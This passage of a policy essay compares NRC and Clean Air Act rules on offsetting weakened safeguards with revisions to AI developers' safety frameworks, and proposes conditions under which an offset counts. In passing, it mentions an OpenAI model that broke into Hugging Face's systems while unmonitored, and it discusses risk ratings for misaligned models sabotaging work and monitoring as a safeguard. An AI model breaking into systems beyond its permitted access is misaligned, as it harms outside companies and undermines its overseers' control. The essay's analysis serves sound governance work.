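In 2012, the NRC endorsed new industry guidance, NEI's *Guidance on Submitting Security Plan Changes* (NEI 11-08, 2012), which eventually replaced the 1995 letter. The guidance sets a much higher standard for claiming an offset. An operator that moves or removes personnel should list every function they performed and show who or what will perform each one afterwards. The operator should also work out what would happen if the new equipment failed, and whether enough armed staff would remain to take over.

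In an example in the guidance, an operator builds a barrier that forces attackers towards the east of the site. The operator moves an armed responder east to cover that route and installs a camera to watch the barrier. The responder used to help watch an area to the west, so another officer takes over this job and becomes the only one able to engage attackers there. NEI accounts for this loss too, because the barrier should keep attackers out of the west. An operator that follows this method traces each loss before judging the plan as a whole.

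The NRC found that operators didn't always do this work. In May 2012, it received a plan change that appeared to reduce effectiveness and came with a list of edits but no explanation. The agency asked the site to restore the old provisions until it could check the change. According to *Examples of failure to follow NEI 11-08* (Felts, 2012), inspectors visited the plant and concluded that the change had not made the plan less effective, which nobody outside could have known from the operator's submission.

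The NRC withdrew Generic Letter 95-08 in April 2014 because new security rules had made it outdated. In the withdrawal notice, NRC (2014) nevertheless repeated that improvements in one area of a plan may offset reductions in another, as long as the plan's overall effectiveness still meets the objectives in the regulations.

### What inspectors check now

Until July 2026, inspectors followed the NRC's *Security Plan Changes* (2024) and checked that a change to a plant's security plan had not broken a regulation, created a site-specific vulnerability, or harmed the operator's ability to detect, assess, intercept and stop attackers. A reduction in one of these abilities counted against the operator if it came "without compensating changes" and left the operator unable to ensure that its protection worked. Inspectors also had to know the plan's earlier changes so that they would notice a series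 of small losses.

The procedure gives the example of a plant with 15 armed responders where the regulations require at least ten. The operator could go down to ten without approval, and without adding anything in return, if its own evaluation found that the plant would still meet the regulations and be adequately protected.

This example shows that judging a plan as a whole can mean two things. A reviewer can ask whether the new plan is as protective as the old one, which requires a matching gain for every loss, or whether it is still protective enough, which requires no gain. The 1995 letter contains both ideas. By 2024 the NRC had settled on the second test and wrote that the regulations were the baseline.

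Under 10 CFR 50.54(p), an operator can give up any security beyond the legal minimum without approval if its evaluation shows that the plant can still be defended. By contrast, 10 CFR 50.59 requires an operator with a low calculated radiation dose to get approval before using up most of its margin.

In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved a proposal to replace eight of the agency's eleven security inspection procedures, including the one on plan changes. King (2026) had submitted the proposal to them in February in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*. Under it, regional inspectors choose samples each year from eight areas, including plan changes, and check the operator's performance against the regulations, its security plan and its own procedures. Inspectors based at the plants follow NRC's *Security Operations* (2026) and give extra attention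 to recent plan changes, but have no separate test for them.

The legal standard is still whether a change decreases the plan's effectiveness. But the NRC now keeps the three-part test only for reference, and inspectors no longer have to review every change that an operator reports. The agency expects the new approach to take about half the resources and to assess a plant's overall security activities instead of a list of separate requirements (*Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, 2026). Inspections have therefore moved towards the whole-plan view.

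### Arguments for netting

AI safety frameworks are only about three years old, and developers are still learning which commitments work. A developer may need to rewrite most of its framework, and a strict screener would flag almost all of the rewrite. If every major revision gets flagged, reviewers learn little from a flag and may spend their time tracking changes in wording when they should be asking whether the new framework works better.

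However, inexperience also makes it harder to weigh gains against losses, because someone who doesn't yet know which commitments matter can't tell whether a new one is worth more than the one it replaces. The NRC already had detailed security regulations and a defined threat when it told operators to judge overall effectiveness. A developer with neither has more reason to look closely at what it is giving up. Reviewers can also screen strictly without reviewing every edit separately, by examining all the losses in a rewrite together.

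Strict tests for revisions may also discourage improvement by locking in commitments that now waste effort. In the example about weapons training, the NRC reasoned that time spent on guns an officer never uses could go towards practice with the ones the officer carries. Skilled evaluators are also scarce at AI companies, and an evaluation that never finds anything takes up time they could spend on one that might.

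The weakness of the argument about wasted effort is that the developer is certain to save the effort but doesn't have to spend it on improvements. The NRC noted that the money "could be used" for better training without requiring operators to use it that way. A developer that wants credit for redirecting its evaluators should commit to the new work in the same revision. As for the worry that developers will make fewer hard commitments, a voluntary promise is useful to outsiders mainly because they can rely on it, and they can't rely on it for much if the developer can withdraw it whenever the framework still seems good enough.

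The most appealing argument for this view is that total risk is what matters. People want to avoid a catastrophe and have no reason to care which clause of a framework prevents it. If a revision makes a catastrophe less likely, sending it for review because one clause became weaker can look like putting paperwork ahead of safety.

Supporters of netting are right about the goal, but a screener can't see total risk. Nuclear security has a partial solution. The law requires the NRC to stage a mock attack on each plant at least once every three years, as King describes. If an operator has traded away too much protection, the exercise may reveal it. AI developers have people attack individual safeguards, but they have no agreed threat for testing a whole framework and nothing like the NRC's numerical risk guidelines for reactors.

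Attackers also look for the weakest point. Better searches at the main gate don't stop attackers who climb an unwatched fence, so a plant can become easier to attack even when most of its defences have improved. The same applies to a developer that strengthens the safeguards on its public models but stops testing models before internal use, because those safeguards don't stop a model from doing damage inside the company. Protective measures depend on each other, which is a good reason to examine them together, but that doesn't mean any gain can make up for any loss.

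### The need for a floor

Security regulations for nuclear plants set a minimum that operators must meet regardless of improvements elsewhere. An operator with 15 armed responders may be able to cut to ten with offsetting improvements, but an operator with ten can't cut to nine, however many cameras it installs, unless the NRC grants an exemption. A mistaken judgment about an offset can therefore deprive a plant of its extra protection but not of the required minimum.

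Even legal minimums can change. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many prescriptive security rules with performance-based requirements. The agency estimates that the whole proposal, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the NRC announcement that the proposal would remove unnecessary burdens "without compromising security". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objected that plant owners could "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorists. With fewer specific requirements, operators would also decide more by overall judgment.

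The floor for a voluntary AI framework is much less clear. Laws may not supply one. California's SB 53, for example, mostly dictates which topics a framework covers, so it could allow the invented revision. The European code's duty to keep frameworks at the state of the art comes closer to a minimum level of protection, but it binds only the developers that signed the code, and people can disagree about what the state of the art is.

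Common practice among developers could serve as another floor, which would stop a single company from falling far behind the rest. But if several companies weakened the same commitment, the floor would drop too, and each company could cite the others to justify its own change.

A developer could also set its own floor by listing a few commitments that it will not weaken in exchange for improvements elsewhere. Reasonable entries would include testing before internal use and a rule against continuing development without adequate safeguards. But the developer could remove an item from the list by the same procedure it uses for any other edit. The NRC had to publish its proposal to change the security rules, give reasons and take public comments, which gave critics a chance to object. A developer could commit to a similar process for changing anything on its list, with several weeks' public notice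 and approval from someone outside the company's management.

A developer that judges its revisions as a whole has little to stop it from lowering its standards unless it must also meet some minimum. If it asks whether the new framework is still protective enough, it also decides what counts as enough. Requiring the new version to be at least as protective as the last would be better, but the developer would then have to show that its gains match its losses, and the 1995 examples are little help with that.

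## The view that offsets count only under conditions

On this view, an improvement can keep a weakened commitment from triggering review only if it meets conditions that reviewers set in advance. If reviewers accepted only certain kinds of gain, a developer could more easily show that its gains match its losses.

Nuclear operators already work with one such condition. Under 10 CFR 50.59, they may assess changes together if the changes are functionally dependent on each other. The NRC settled on this test in the 1990s, after a dispute with the industry over looser tests.

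### How the NRC stopped crediting offsets

The dispute was about what counts as one change. The NRC's *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (NUREG-1606), a draft of April 1997, describes the staff's concern that an operator could combine several changes to its plant, call them a single change and evaluate only their total effect, without evaluating each one.

Industry guidance had moved in this direction. The 1989 edition let operators use compensating effects, such as new administrative controls, to offset an increase in the probability of some accidents. In its August 1996 draft, NEI suggested that even two independent changes could offset each other, as long as there was no net increase in probability or consequences. That October, NEI sent the NRC a paper on bundling related changes.

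The NRC's earlier instructions to inspectors also allowed offsets if the increase in probability was negligible and the compensating action "clearly outweighs" it. A screener would have had to do much of an evaluation to apply this test. It is also hard to see why an operator would need an offset for a negligible increase.

By 1997 the staff had abandoned this position because it might conflict with the rule's wording. The rule then required an operator to get approval for any change if the probability of an accident "may be increased", and the staff thought this applied even when it was uncertain whether the probability had increased. The NRC warned that an operator could face enforcement action if it treated a change to one system and an offsetting change to another as a single integrated change.

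That legal reason mostly stopped applying in 1999, when the NRC amended the rule to allow minimal increases without approval, but the agency did not go back to crediting offsets. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a set of instructions for inspectors, gives a reason that doesn't depend on the old wording. A change that adds safety should not prevent the NRC from reviewing another change that would need approval on its own.

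This second reason also applies to AI frameworks. Screening is meant to get somebody to look at a loss, and reviewers cannot judge how serious that loss is from an unrelated gain.

### The test for linked changes

The test that survived is interdependence, meaning that a change to one system requires a change to another. In an example from NEI, an operator upgrades a pump, and the new pump needs a change to the cooling water supply, so the operator can assess both changes together. Two changes to the same piece of equipment also count as one. But if the operator could make the first change without affecting the other system, the operator must assess the two changes separately.

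The NRC specified that a change "requires" an improvement elsewhere only if the need comes from the function or performance of the equipment. Otherwise, an operator could have argued that its change requires an improvement because the change would need approval without one, which would have made this test circular.

Suppose an operator lets a diesel generator start more slowly and adds a battery in another building to compensate. The generator works the same way with or without the battery, so the changes are separate. If the battery instead powered the safety equipment that the generator supplies during the extra delay, that equipment would depend on both the battery and the generator, and the operator could assess the two changes together.

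Linking changes doesn't always help the operator. The upgraded pump may take cooling water from other equipment, and the operator has to count that loss too. Additions to a plant also need screening for their effects on what is already there.

NEI widened the test in its February 2000 draft to let an operator also evaluate changes together if they were "performed collectively to address a design or operational issue". NEI's only example was the pump, which passes the original test anyway. Later industry guidance on digital equipment kept the wider wording and applied it to screening. The NRC's 2001 instructions to inspectors are narrower and treat changes as linked only if they are interdependent and "not separable for functional reasons".

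The wider wording has a sensible case behind it, because some problems call for several independent measures. To protect a plant against flooding, an operator might raise a wall, move a pump and change a patrol route. Someone who looked at each measure alone could miss their combined effect on flood risk.

However, the operator chooses how to describe the issue. "Improving emergency power" would cover both the slower generator and the unrelated battery, so the operator could bundle them again. People can state a common purpose for almost any set of changes, but whether the changes share a function depends on how the equipment works. An AI developer could say that its whole rewrite is meant to "modernise our approach to catastrophic risk", which would link the lost test to the quarterly reports and every other change.

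The eight evaluation criteria limit the damage at a nuclear plant because operators have to address each one separately, even for linked changes. AI frameworks have no such criteria, so a developer that borrowed the test for linked changes should borrow only the original version.

### Temporary measures for broken equipment

Operators do rely on compensating measures when something breaks. In another of NEI's examples, a sensor that measures the oil level in a reactor coolant pump fails and sets off a continuous alarm. A second, working sensor shares the alarm, so staff would no longer notice if that sensor detected a problem. They start using other means to check the oil level that the failed sensor measured, and the operator proposes to disconnect the failed sensor so the alarm works again for the second one.

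When an operator disconnects a failed sensor as a compensating measure, the operator screens the disconnection rather than the failure. If disconnecting the sensor affects nothing else described in the plant's safety report, the measure needs no full evaluation. An operator therefore has to check a compensating measure for side effects, even though it is meant to make the plant safer.

The measure doesn't excuse the broken sensor, which the operator must still repair promptly under a separate rule. Thompson (1997) wrote in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, the staff paper that sent the draft guidance to the NRC's commissioners, that the operator may wait if the repair needs a shutdown or special equipment that isn't available. But if the operator passes up the first good opportunity, the NRC would treat the fault as "a de facto change to the facility",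 which needs its own evaluation.

The NRC was initially stricter about such faults, and under the 1997 draft a plant could not restart after a shutdown if an unresolved fault needed the agency's approval. Callan (1997), in *Integration and Evaluation of Results from Recent Lessons-Learned Reviews*, reported that this was among the most criticized positions in 46 comment letters, mostly from utilities. The staff agreed that the policy had drawn too much attention to minor problems and proposed letting plants restart if all necessary equipment worked and the plants complied with their technical specifications.

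AI developers could use a similar arrangement. Suppose the system that runs a developer's capability tests fails a week before staff are due to start using a new model. Until the tests can run, the developer might limit the model to five people and record everything they do with it. This needn't count as a revision of the framework if the developer sets a date for resuming the tests and checks that the extra monitoring doesn't take staff away from other safeguards. If the developer still doesn't run the tests once the system is working again, the developer has in effect dropped its promise, and reviewers should treat this as a weakening.

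### Netting under the Clean Air Act

US air pollution law allows netting at the screening stage, unlike the NRC's rule for plant changes. The air pollution rule, section 52.21 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers large industrial plants in areas that meet national air quality standards. A plant needs a permit before it starts building a "major modification". The eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, a continuously updated online text of the rule, gives the operator two steps for deciding whether a project is a major modification.

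The operator first calculates whether the project would significantly increase emissions of a pollutant. If not, the project isn't a major modification. If it would, the operator adds in other recent increases and decreases at the plant, and the project is a major modification only if the net increase is also significant.

The operator can count a decrease in the second step only under these conditions:

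- **Timing:** It took place no earlier than five years before construction starts, and no later than the date when the new emissions begin.
- **No double counting:** The authorities haven't already relied on it in issuing the plant a permit that is still in effect.
- **Enforceability:** The authorities can enforce it in practice from the day construction begins.
- **Comparable significance:** It matters about as much for public health and welfare as the increase does.

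Suppose an increase of 40 tons a year counts as significant for sulphur dioxide. A factory plans a new boiler that will emit 70 tons. Three years ago, it closed an old boiler that emitted 50 tons. If the decrease meets the other conditions, the net increase is 20 tons and the factory doesn't need the permit. If it had closed the old boiler six years before construction, the decrease would be too old to count.

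The factory also has to count other increases from the same period. If another project had added 30 tons two years ago, the net increase would be 50 tons and the factory would need a permit. An AI developer that wants credit for a recent improvement should likewise have to list everything it has weakened since then.

The size of the credit depends on how much the old boiler actually emitted. Even if its permit had allowed 100 tons, the factory would get credit for only the 50 tons the boiler emitted. This prevents operators from selling a right they weren't using.

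The air rule doesn't need the two boilers to be linked in function, because it compares amounts of the same pollutant from the same plant. AI developers have no comparable unit for measuring the protection that a test or a report provides, so they need the NRC's condition more.

The air rule also has a gap, because the operator can count decreases within the project itself in the first step, where the four conditions don't apply. In May 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to tighten this by redefining "project" and requiring that decreases in the first step be enforceable (EPA 2024). In July 2026, the clause on counting those decreases still contained no such requirement. As with NEI's wider test for linked changes, an operator can gain credit by treating more of its changes as one project. Conditions for AI frameworks should therefore apply to every offset in a revision, however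 the developer groups the changes.

### Five conditions for AI frameworks

The nuclear and air pollution rules suggest five conditions. An offset would count at screening only if:

1. it addresses the same hazard as the weakened commitment
2. it has a functional link to the weakened commitment, meaning that it does the same protective job
3. it is at least as firm, so a soft commitment can't offset the loss of a hard one
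4. it is in force before the weakening takes effect
5. outsiders can check whether the developer is keeping it

A revision wouldn't automatically pass because its offset met all five conditions. The screener could consider the gain and the loss together, but would still have to conclude that the protection was no worse. The NRC's inspectors expect an evaluation whenever an operator can't rule out an adverse effect, and the same default would suit AI developers. No offset could justify lowering a framework below its floor.

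The quarterly reports in the invented revision are a weak offset under the first condition. They cover the risks of all the developer's models, so they would probably discuss internal use. But a developer could get almost any offset accepted by describing the hazard as "catastrophic risk", so the screener should define the hazard as narrowly as the lost commitment did. Here the hazard is harm from a model that staff use before anyone has tested it, and a report published weeks later does little about that harm.

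The reports clearly fail the condition on function, because dropping the test creates no need for them. If anything, dropping it weakens them, because its results would have supplied much of their evidence. Without the test, the developer will know less about its newest models and have less to tell the public.

The reports meet the firmness condition because both promises are hard commitments. They would not meet it if the developer had promised reports "where appropriate", or had kept the right to skip one whenever its leadership saw no need.

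The promise to test ends on the day the revision takes effect, but the first report may not appear for another three months, and staff could start using several untested models in that time. Nuclear operators face a similar problem when they install equipment during one shutdown and connect it during the next. The NRC's inspectors expect them to consider the half-finished state as well as the final one. The developer could easily avoid a gap in testing by continuing to test until it has published the first report.

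The reports do best on the last condition, since anyone can see whether a report has come out. That makes them easier to check than the lost test, which took place inside the company. The developer should also record publicly which loss the reports are meant to offset. Otherwise it could use them again a year later to excuse another loss, the kind of reuse that the air rule's ban on double counting is meant to prevent.

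Because an offset has to meet all five conditions, the revision would go to evaluation.

Close monitoring from the first hour of internal use would be a much better offset, although it can only catch dangerous behaviour after it has started. The promise would have to cover every model, unlike OpenAI's new monitoring, which left out the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Outsiders would also need a way to check the monitoring, such as an auditor with access to the records. Even then, a screener would probably send the revision to evaluation, because the monitoring comes later than the test did.

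A developer would have a clear case for passing the screening test if it dropped a promise that its own staff would run certain tests, after hiring an outside laboratory to run them by the same deadline. The same protection would remain even though the promise was gone. The contract would have to start before the old promise ended, and the laboratory would have to confirm publicly that it had done the work.

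A developer might instead defend the revision by pointing to a safeguard it already had, such as limits on which staff can use a new model. This safeguard can't offset the loss of the test, because it was already in place when the test was removed. It may be a reason to think the test was unnecessary, but that is a question for the evaluation. Similarly, under the NRC's 1997 draft, a change may well need approval if the operator can show that it does no harm only by relying on assumptions that its safety report never used before.

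### Arguments at the screening stage

Critics of this approach could object that it turns a quick test into a negotiation. A strict screener only has to notice that a commitment has become weaker. A screener who applies conditions also has to decide what the hazard is and what the old commitment was for, and the people who want the revision will have answers ready. The nuclear industry and the NRC argued for years over when changes could count as one, even though they were dealing with pumps and valves, whose functions engineers had already written down.

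The developer can avoid most of this argument during screening by checking the easiest conditions first. A screener can usually tell from the text whether an offset is as firm as the old commitment, when it takes effect and what outsiders will be able to see. Many offsets would fail these checks before anyone needed to discuss their function.

In the remaining cases, if the screener and the developer's managers can't quickly agree that an offset does the same job, their disagreement should lead to a closer evaluation. The managers would then gain little by prolonging the argument.

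This doesn't solve the problem completely. At a company that reviews its own revisions, a screener may be reluctant to admit doubt. Publishing the answers to all five questions would help, because outsiders could challenge a far-fetched claim about function. But strict screening is still harder to manipulate, and anyone who prefers conditions accepts some extra risk in return for fewer unnecessary reviews.

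### Whether real offsets would qualify

Few of the improvements in real revisions would meet all five conditions. The threshold that Anthropic added in October 2024 doesn't serve the same purpose as the more frequent testing it gave up. OpenAI's April 2025 revision added a category for AI self-improvement and removed the one for persuasion, which is a different hazard.

Anthropic's version 3.4 comes closer, because the narrower promise of staff access and the new promise to disclose redactions both concern information left out of the public version of a Risk Report. But telling the public that something is missing doesn't let any more employees read it. Under the logic of the air rule, the company would also get little credit for the disclosure promise because it already met that standard, although it can no longer abandon the practice without breaking a promise.

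Conditions this hard to meet might discourage developers from making improvements at all. According to Callan, utilities raised a similar concern in 1997, complaining that the NRC's draft guidance would hinder design improvements and compensating measures. However, the test for linked changes was not among the six topics that drew most of the comments, so it was probably not their main concern.

An offset that fails the conditions can still count in the evaluation, so the developer loses only the option of making the change without a full review.

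Conditions could also lead developers to design better revisions. An operator whose change would need approval can cancel it, apply for approval or redesign it. A developer that wanted to replace its test with monitoring could run both for six months, publish what each caught, and drop the test only if the monitoring had missed nothing important. Its offset would then be much stronger, and reviewers would have evidence to examine.

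Strict screening at nuclear plants already includes this exception, because operators may assess linked changes together. Supporters of strict screening might still object that the exception isn't worth having if almost nothing qualifies for it. But without it, a screener who compared the old and new texts would have to flag even the move to an outside laboratory. Reviewers who saw too many such flags would learn to approve revisions without reading them closely.

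The exception's importance depends on how often developers replace one safeguard with another that does the same job. Such replacements may be common in routine updates, where companies have little reason to publicly describe them as offsets. If they are rare, a developer could drop the conditions and review every weakening with little extra work.

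## Whether a gain in one commitment can be measured against a loss in another

Even when an offset meets all five conditions, somebody has to decide whether the gain is as large as the loss. To calculate this, a reviewer needs a unit that fits both. The simplest is expected harm, the average harm per year over a long period:

expected harm = frequency × severity

Suppose an accident with an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cause 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.01 units a year. The developer then drops a test that helped prevent the accident, which doubles the chance, and adds a rapid shutdown procedure, which halves the harm. The expected harm is still 0.01 units a year (2 in 10,000 times 50).

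This result assumes that the shutdown always works. If it works only 60 percent of the time, the average accident causes 70 units of harm (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100), and the expected harm rises by 40 percent to 0.014. To make up for the lost test at that reliability, the shutdown would have to cut the harm from 100 units to about 17 whenever it worked.

A strict screener would flag this revision without needing any of these numbers, because the accident has become more likely. A screener who weighs gains against losses would pass it if the shutdown were certain to work and flag it if the shutdown had a 60 percent chance of working. The outcome would then depend on a reliability figure that probably comes from the people who want the revision. A screener who applies conditions would notice that the two measures serve different purposes, since the test prevents the accident and the shutdown only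 limits the damage. The revision would go to evaluation, where reviewers could examine the reliability figure properly.

Reliability also depends on whether the developer uses a safeguard. Anthropic has automatic filters, called classifiers, meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Laboratory tests of the filters could not have revealed this.

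### How the NRC nets risk when it has numbers

Nuclear operators can calculate some of these quantities. Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), explains how they can use the results to support a request to change a plant's licence. The guide covers only changes that need the NRC's approval, not those that operators make themselves under 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC therefore allows operators to offset one calculated risk against another, but as part of a full review by its own staff.

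An operator calculates how much the change would increase the yearly frequency of core damage and of a large early release, which is a release of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. The guide sets limits for each.

| Per reactor per year | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Very small increase, usually acceptable without calculating the plant's total | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 |
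| Small increase, considered only if the plant's total is low enough | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Total the plant must stay below in that case | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. It treats these limits as approximate and examines requests near them more closely. It also expects operators to track the cumulative effect of their changes, which makes it harder to reach a large loss through a series of small ones.

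A change must satisfy both sets of limits. If the accident in the invented example were core damage, doubling its frequency would add 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the largest increase that the NRC would normally consider. Halving the harm would not offset that increase, because the core damage figure doesn't measure harm.

Operators can offset an increase in a risk figure with a decrease in the same figure by submitting the changes as a combined request. If one change adds 3 in a million to the frequency of core damage and another subtracts 2.5 in a million, the net increase is 0.5 in a million, which counts as very small. However, if any part of the request increases risk, the operator has to calculate the effect of each part and address its uncertainty.

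Changes to a nuclear plant that are bundled together should normally be related, although the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't rule out unrelated ones. Together, they should not increase the risk from accident sequences that already contribute significantly to the plant's total risk, or turn minor sequences into significant ones. If the operator later alters one of the changes, it must check whether the original bundle is still acceptable.

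The NRC also says that operators should not accept a higher risk from likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in return for a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes, even if both involve the same safety function. One good reason for this rule is that estimates for rare events rest on less experience, so the gain is less certain than the loss. A developer would make a similar trade if it accepted more everyday cybercrime in return for protection against a kind of attack that nobody has yet seen.

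### Why good numbers are not enough

A change that meets the numerical limits must also preserve defence in depth and sufficient safety margins. The NRC requires this mainly because the calculation can't include failures that nobody has foreseen. Several layers of protection give a plant some chance of surviving such a failure.

The operator has to consider each layer in turn: avoiding disturbances, preventing core damage, containing radioactive material, and protecting the public if it escapes. A change should not make any layer significantly less effective. The risk calculation can support the operator's case, but it can't be the only evidence that the layers remain balanced.

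This limits netting but doesn't forbid it. The NRC says it doesn't want to stop operators from changing how they achieve defence in depth, and it accepts that a new defence against a shared cause of failure can make up for a weaker old one. It is more cautious about replacing equipment with programmes such as training and inspections. The same concern would apply if an AI developer removed a filter that automatically blocks dangerous requests and told staff to look out for them instead.

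The NRC could have let operators remove every measure that wasn't needed for adequate protection. It allowed only small increases in risk because its estimates were uncertain and new safety issues kept emerging, even in a mature industry. NRC (1999) called the caution of asking "what if we are wrong" a principal strength of its traditional rules, many of them written without numerical estimates of risk. AI developers have more reason to be cautious because their industry is younger and their models change every few months.

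### What a single total hides

A calculation that weighs a gain in one safeguard against a loss in another can be badly wrong if the safeguards fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer has two checks, and each misses a dangerous ability one time in ten. If the misses are unrelated, both checks miss it one time in 100. If half of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as a mistaken belief about what the model can do, both miss it about five times in 100. A developer could therefore replace one check with another that is just as accurate and still make it about five times as likely that both fail.

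The break-in at Hugging Face shows how two safeguards could fail together. If a capability test had led OpenAI to underestimate its model and therefore leave its new monitoring off, both the test and the monitoring would have failed. The NRC asks operators to use engineering judgment as well as calculation to look for new shared causes of failure.

A total also leaves out who bears the harm. In the original invented revision, the test before internal use protects outside companies whose systems an untested model might reach. If the developer dropped the test and improved the filters on its public products, total expected harm might stay the same, but some of the risk would move to companies that had never agreed to deal with the developer. They could reasonably object that somebody else's gain doesn't compensate them.

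The NRC's figures address part of this problem because they are proxies for risks to individuals. Core damage frequency is a proxy for a person's risk of dying from cancer later, and large early release frequency is a proxy for the risk of dying soon after an accident. The agency's safety goals compare these risks with the other risks people face. An operator therefore can't justify a high risk to its neighbours by pointing to benefits for people elsewhere.

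Some safeguards also produce information. A capability test may stop a dangerous model, but the developer also learns from it which other safeguards the model needs. A reviewer who counts only the accidents the test prevents will undervalue it. Dropping the test also makes it harder to find out later whether dropping it was a mistake. The NRC reduces this problem by expecting operators to monitor equipment after a change and check that their assumptions still hold.

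A reviewer who compares only ratings can also miss a loss of information. In August 2026, Anthropic kept its rating for the risks from automated AI research at "low". According to an outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company did so with less confidence because its best tests had saturated: models scored too well for the tests to show much about their limits.

### Reports as offsets

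A public report reduces the risk of an accident only if it reveals a problem, a reader recognises the problem, and somebody gets the developer to fix it in time. If each step had an even chance of success, given that the one before had succeeded, the report would lead to a timely fix for one problem in eight.

People do act on such reports. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and expected the company to change the public version in line with METR's updated review. This is evidence that outside scrutiny can improve a report, but it is weaker evidence that a report makes models safer, because that happens only if the company changes what it does with them.

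Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological weapon filters on 14 August 2026, about four months after the gap ended, so the disclosure could not have protected anyone during that time. It may still do some good, because outsiders can now ask for evidence that the filters run everywhere they should. A company that knows it will have to publish such failures may also look for them sooner. Both benefits are hard to quantify.

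A report is worth more if its readers have power over the developer. In April 2026, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The trust elects most of the board, so it has more influence than an ordinary reader. A developer that wants credit for a report could go further and promise to suspend internal use of a model whenever a report documents a specified problem. Reviewers could then assess the suspension as a safeguard triggered by the report.

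### Estimates of AI risk

The capability thresholds in most safety frameworks don't limit how much harm a model is likely to cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, contrast these thresholds with US aviation rules, which require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. They propose calculating AI risk by multiplying how often people attempt something harmful, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm success would cause.

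A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. The researchers first estimated the expected yearly dollar losses without AI. They then asked experts how much AI would help attackers at each step, given the hardest benchmark tasks it could solve, and combined the answers in a simulation.

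Experts are scarce, so the researchers also used language models to simulate them. They compared the two groups on ransomware attacks against small businesses:

| Estimate | How the simulated experts compared with the human ones |
|---|---|
| Chance that a step in the attack succeeds | Within 6 percent on average, and never more than 15 percent apart |
| Quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage | Often lower, by up to 70 percent |
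| Increase in total risk due to AI | Much lower, sometimes by more than a factor of ten |

The simulated experts gave similar estimates of the chances of success, but their differences on the other factors compounded when the factors were multiplied together. A reviewer can't use estimates that differ tenfold to decide whether expected harm has risen by 40 percent. If the same experts assessed both versions of a framework, some of the error might cancel out, but only if they made similar mistakes about the old safeguard and the new one.

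In two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the calculation implied that AI available in October 2025 reduced the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to how those experts handled uncertainty. They call all the results illustrative and warn against treating them as forecasts. The models behind the estimates are also more than a year old, a long time in this field.

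*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to make such estimates. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. Most AI risk models also treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

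Jackson and colleagues also warn that many estimates may be lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. Anthropic similarly limited its February 2026 report to a few particularly salient catastrophic risks. These omissions can bias a comparison of gains and losses. If a new safeguard protects against attacks included in the calculation, and the lost one protected mainly against attacks left out of it, the reviewer will count all of the gain and little of the loss.

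The workshop's findings also offer some support for netting. Two risk models may produce very different estimates of the damage but the same ranking of two safeguards by how much of it they prevent. When a developer replaces one safeguard with the other, that ranking may be all a reviewer needs. But a ranking isn't enough for a revision with several parts. A reviewer who knows that safeguard A is better than B, and B better than C, can't tell whether adding B and C makes up for losing A.

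### Ratings in words and scores

Anthropic's published assessments describe overall risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February 2026 and "very low, but higher than for previous models" that spring, then raised the rating to "low" in August.

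These ratings are useful warnings, but a reviewer can't subtract one from another. The spring wording shows that risk can rise noticeably within a category. If "very low" covered everything from one in a million to one in 10,000, the risk could grow a hundredfold and keep the same rating. Without a published range, nobody outside the company can tell how much the risk grew between February and August.

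Some developers try a compromise that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls semi-quantitative estimation, in which assessors give numbers to judgments they would otherwise express in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that scores each hazard from 1 to 64. It adds the scores for how long the hazard lasts and how suddenly it begins, adds the scores for how hard it is to detect and to predict, and multiplies the two sums by a score for frequency. The reviewers couldn't find out how the developer arrived at the individual scores.

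Such a system supplies the common unit that netting needs only if the developer ties each score to a measured range. Otherwise, multiplying the scores gives little information about the actual risk. For example, if a revision raised the frequency score from 1 to 2 and halved one of the two sums, the total would stay the same, but a frequency score of 2 might mean twice as often as a score of 1, or a hundred times as often.

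Nuclear regulators took a long time to develop better risk estimates. According to the NRC, the first systematic estimates of reactor accident probabilities came in 1975, and the agency adopted its general policy on using them in 1995. Researchers may progress faster with AI, especially in cybersecurity, where attacks are common enough to provide data. For now, estimates of AI risk can help reviewers evaluate a revision, but they aren't good enough to justify skipping the evaluation.

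### Which commitments can be compared

Comparisons work best when the old and new commitments protect against the same thing and reviewers can measure both in the same way.

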